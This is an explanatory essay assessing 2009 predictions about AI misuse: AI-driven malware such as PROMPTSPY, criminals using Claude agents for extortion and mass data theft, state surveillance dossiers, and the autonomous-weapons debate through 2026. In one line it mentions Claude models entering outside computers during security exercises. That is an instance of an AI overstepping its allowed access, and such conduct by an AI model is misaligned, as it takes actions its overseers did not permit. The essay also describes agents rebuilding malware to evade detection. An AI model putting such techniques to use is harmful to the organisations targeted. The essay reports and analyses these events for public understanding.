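In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), the company's team for tracking hackers, reported that attackers had begun using a new kind of AI-enabled malware in live operations. The nearest match to the panel's virus is PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered. Unlike older spyware, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), PROMPTSPY sends a description of the screen to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which replies with where to tap or swipe. It can also capture the owner's PIN or unlock pattern, which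 lets the attacker back in later.

Unlike the virus the panel imagined, PROMPTSPY has little intelligence of its own and relies on a model that the public can use. The company running the model can therefore cut the attacker off, a defense that was missing from the 2009 scenario. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no infected apps in its official store. PROMPTSPY also does only part of what the panel described, since it can operate a phone but falls far short of learning to impersonate the phone's owner.

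Malware of this kind still seems to be rare. The FBI's 42 complaints are weak evidence of this, since most victims cannot tell what is inside a malicious program, but Google's findings also suggest it. Google reported in the February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May it said attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, much as other people do.

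In a more serious case, Google reported in May that criminals had obtained a working attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and that AI had very probably helped them find and exploit it. Google inferred AI's involvement from the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. The criminals had planned to use the attack on a mass scale. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped them in time.

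The "cockroach stage" also seems less far-fetched now. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. This is close to what Horvitz imagined in 2014. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The MetaFilter commenter was right that viruses have antidotes, but an antidote is less useful if attackers can get round it automatically.

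### Break-ins and dossiers

A thief can get far more personal data from a company than from one person's phone. In 2025 a criminal used Claude in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. Some ransom demands reached six figures, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*.

The cases in Anthropic's 2026 report are larger. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. They also reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate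 then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The thieves often did not understand the systems they were robbing. Mitchell had assumed that criminals would match the researchers' skill, but by 2026 they could pay for AI that supplied it. Some avoided paying by running their attacks on their victims' AI accounts. Anthropic summarized the change as "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so these agents were following instructions, unlike the Claude models that entered outside computers during security exercises.

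These cases are good evidence of what criminals can now do, but they don't reliably show how often criminals do it, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and can see only the misuse of its own models.

The "deep and long-term learning and reasoning about individuals" that the interim report described now happens, and criminals do some of it. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude to analyse stolen data and profile the victims. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns, and also built a search engine for exposing individuals.

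But the most thorough profiling in Anthropic's 2026 report was done for governments. An operator linked to Iran automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from that feature.

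Horvitz and Selman's warning included hostile governments, but they pictured malware. Mali's system collects its data from the phone networks, so it doesn't need to infect anyone's phone, and intrusion detection would do little to stop it. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system runs on local AI models, so the ban did not affect it.

Some of the defensive work the panel wanted now exists. Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws in software and another, CodeMender, to repair them. The marketing professor whom Arshad consulted recommends a much simpler defense against cloned voices, a safe word that each family chooses in advance.

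## Autonomous weapons: prominent in the article, brief in the panel's report

Horvitz and Selman's interim report spends half a paragraph on malicious software but only four words on weapons. It lists medical therapy and "the targeting of weapons" as two kinds of high-stakes decision that machines "might one-day" make or advise on. Markoff gave weapons far more attention. Predator drones were among his first examples, and he reported that machines able to kill on their own were close or already here. Colgrass summarized this for Newser's readers as "autonomous robotic killers are coming—if they're not here already".

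The four words come from the chairs' account of Waltz's subgroup on ethics and law. Its members asked whether existing law, including liability law, was adequate for machines that make such decisions. Liability matters for weapons because someone may have to answer for civilian deaths. But the chairs didn't apply the liability question to weapons or recommend anything about them, although AAAI had asked the panel to consider policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

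They also treated machine targeting as something for the future, though Horvitz presumably knew in 2009 that it already existed. Five years later, in his plan for AI100, he gave warfare its own heading and wrote that weapon systems had used AI "for decades" to advise people, navigate and find targets, with "different levels of autonomy".

### Who chooses the target

Whether Markoff was right depends on what counts as killing "on their own". The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches its camera feed, picks the target and decides to fire. A guided missile steers itself to a target that a person has picked, while an autonomous weapon also picks the target.

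Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) explained in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* how autonomous weapons change that last step. For centuries, a soldier aimed at a particular thing before firing. With an autonomous weapon, someone writes a rule in advance, whatever fits the rule becomes a target, and the person who wrote it may never see the people the weapon kills.

They also quoted the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which says that an autonomous weapon, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, known as having a human "on the loop". A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot fire until a person tells it to.

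The Predator was not autonomous by this definition. The United States first deployed it in Bosnia in July 1995. According to the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), the American forces had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and more than 7,000 in 2010. That growth was a good reason for a newspaper to write about drones, but it was mostly in remotely controlled aircraft. Even Arlidge, who tended to exaggerate, wrote that human operators controlled the Predators, though he thought the aircraft were becoming more autonomous.

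Arlidge's other example was the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot that Samsung had developed for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. He wrote that it had "shoot-to-kill" capability. Velez-Green (2015) wrote in *The South Korean Sentry* that its cameras and its heat and motion detectors could spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. It could also issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a machine gun at a range of up to 800 metres.

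Accounts differ on whether the sentry could fire without an operator. Samsung said a person had to turn a key and press a button to fire it, and a company spokesman repeated in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012) also described the sentry as firing only "if a human grants the command", and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

Velez-Green believed that the robot could fire by itself. The leader of Samsung's team had said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, and Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make it. This is weak evidence, because an engineer who held that view might well have built the robot to require a human decision. His better evidence was a report for the US Office of Naval Research that described an autonomous mode. He admitted that nobody could be sure, and said that after so much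 bad press neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode.

The sentry may not have been deployed in 2009. South Korea had halted its plan to replace human guards along parts of the border with sensors and armed robots, according to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008). In a year-long test, the sensors had failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. Velez-Green dated the first reported test of the SGR-A1 in the zone to 2010.

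### Sharkey's warning about "dumb" machines

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was not on the panel. He became worried about armed robots in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. He set out his argument in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), published on 13 August, the same month as the interim report.

The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from soldiers, and to keep the harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Sharkey said that robots could not tell civilians from soldiers, and that "there's no software that can make a robot proportional". He thought the military had taken its idea of AI from science fiction, and he warned against mistaking advances in speech or face recognition for real intelligence. He thought the danger was that people would give "dumb" machines the capacity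 to kill.

None of this requires superintelligence. The slow progress that made the panel sceptical about an intelligence explosion gave Sharkey reason for alarm, because a less capable machine is more likely to mistake a farmer for a fighter. A reader could accept everything the panel said about runaway machines and still fear armed robots. Arlidge missed this distinction. He quoted Sharkey's worry that the police might use such robots during riots, but put it under a headline about a robot revolt, the danger Sharkey had set aside.

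Sharkey was less clear about timing. He said the danger "is here today", but he also called armed robots that decide whom to kill "the next thing that is coming". He may have meant that the armed vehicles already existed but were not yet autonomous.

### The case for letting machines decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin took nearly the opposite view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argued that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers, and that even imperfect machines might then kill fewer civilians and destroy less property. The comparison depends partly on how badly soldiers can behave, and robots do not panic or want revenge. Arkin took most of the argument from a book he had published in spring 2009, a few months before Markoff's article.

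Arkin and Sharkey could both be right, because Arkin was writing about what machines might do after more research, and Sharkey about what they could do at the time. But armies may not wait for the research. In a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School, Arkin himself said that "lethal autonomy is already here", and that such systems were "creeping up on us" through continuous small improvements. If so, the weapons were arriving before anyone had shown that they could behave better than soldiers.

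Velez-Green instead argued from deterrence. Activists feared that robots would make war cheaper and therefore more likely. He replied that a fixed sentry with a short range makes invasion harder and doesn't help its owner invade anyone. He argued for putting the human on the loop because operators who have to approve every shot may not keep up if attackers come in waves at several points.

Velez-Green conceded that the sensors could not tell soldiers from civilians, but thought this mattered little in a place without civilians. Samsung's engineers had programmed the sentry to treat anyone in the zone as an enemy, and most North Korean refugees leave through China. This is a sensible answer to Sharkey's first objection, but it depends on the zone being empty of civilians, and the South Koreans had judged their sensors partly on whether they could detect refugees crossing it. A refugee's safety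 would depend on the robot recognising raised hands. Velez-Green also proposed off switches, but admitted that an operator would probably use one too late to save the first people wrongly shot.

### What AI researchers did next

In his 2015 slides, Selman thought the AI community could agree on a ban on developing autonomous lethal drones. Restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because driverless cars and automated trading also need autonomous systems. A workable ban would therefore have to apply to the weapons rather than the technology used to build them.

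That July many of his colleagues called for such a ban. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both AI professors, announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The panel had presented its highlights at the same conference series six years earlier. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that the signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies. The Future of Life Institute, which helped organise the letter, later counted 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people among the signatories, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015).

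At least four members of the 2009 panel signed in support of a ban. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Grosz, Mitchell, Oren Etzioni and Horvitz. Horvitz's entry mentions that he co-chaired the panel, whose report had only four words on weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. Its definition of autonomous weapons excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and therefore the Predator. The signatories argued that an arms race was almost inevitable if any major power pressed ahead with these weapons. They also argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

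The letter's signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" seems to leave a border sentry like Samsung's outside the ban. The letter is weaker on the other side's arguments. It concedes in half a sentence that robots might reduce casualties for their owner, but does not answer Arkin's claim that robots might also spare civilians.

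Pattillo (2015), in *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, counted 1,821 articles about the letter in dozens of languages. The New York Times named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in its headline, although neither was an AI researcher. In 2009 computer scientists had complained that the same newspaper made their field sound like science fiction, but AI researchers wrote the alarming content of this letter themselves.

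Ganascia and colleagues thought the signatories had exaggerated in saying that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Existing weapons recognised targets by matching sensor signals to stored signatures. This worked for large objects such as tanks and radars, but the software could not tell whether civilians were standing nearby. Ganascia and colleagues also pointed out that if people cannot tell from a photograph whether a child is a soldier or playing at war, a machine cannot learn to do so from the same photograph. They expected such problems to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

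This is a good argument that a lawful autonomous weapon is hard to build, but it gives little reason to think that nobody will build an unlawful one. Ganascia and colleagues themselves noted that a rule as crude as "target is moving" needs no AI, and Sharkey had feared that armies would use machines that were not good enough.

### Weapons and rules in 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that by November 2026 more than 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, also said armies were deploying the technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle".

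These statements are decent evidence that AI has been used in war, but weaker evidence that machines choose whom to kill, since "AI in the targeting cycle" could mean software that suggests a target to an officer, who then decides. The statements also come from governments and campaigners who want a treaty. But the countries most reluctant to accept binding rules include those that have the technology, which suggests they expect to use it.

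On 21 November, after five days of talks in Geneva, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument". According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), delegates settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" and every decision needed consensus. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

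The talks produced an agreed task and a timetable after 13 years of discussion, so Mills's headline saying they had collapsed is too harsh. But the agreement was weak. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the delegates had left open whether any rules would be legally binding. Mills also listed Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

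The Pentagon has set a faster timetable. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if no legislation passes.

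Despite the command's name, its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which could also include remotely piloted drones. There is more about price than autonomy in the plan. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, and he expects cheap, mass-produced drones to defeat expensive weapons in the same way. The 2015 signatories had also predicted cheap mass production, but they cited it as a reason for a ban.

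### Whether "here or soon" was right

Autonomous weapons in the loosest sense existed long before 2009, since a landmine reacts to a signal and kills without any further human decision. But few readers of a newspaper article about intelligent machines would have thought of landmines.

The examples that Markoff and Arlidge gave don't prove that autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, were "here." The Predator doesn't meet the definition, and the Samsung sentry meets it only if the company's denials were false. Arkin's remark is some evidence for the claim, but he was describing a gradual development, and some of what he called lethal autonomy may have been quite simple.

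"Here" was almost certainly wrong for the weapon that the 2015 signatories feared, one that searches for particular people, because Horvitz and thousands of other researchers still put it years away in 2015. "Soon" is more defensible. Seventeen years after the article, governments are debating rules for such weapons and citing the war in Ukraine as their example, though there is still little public evidence that machines there select their own human targets.
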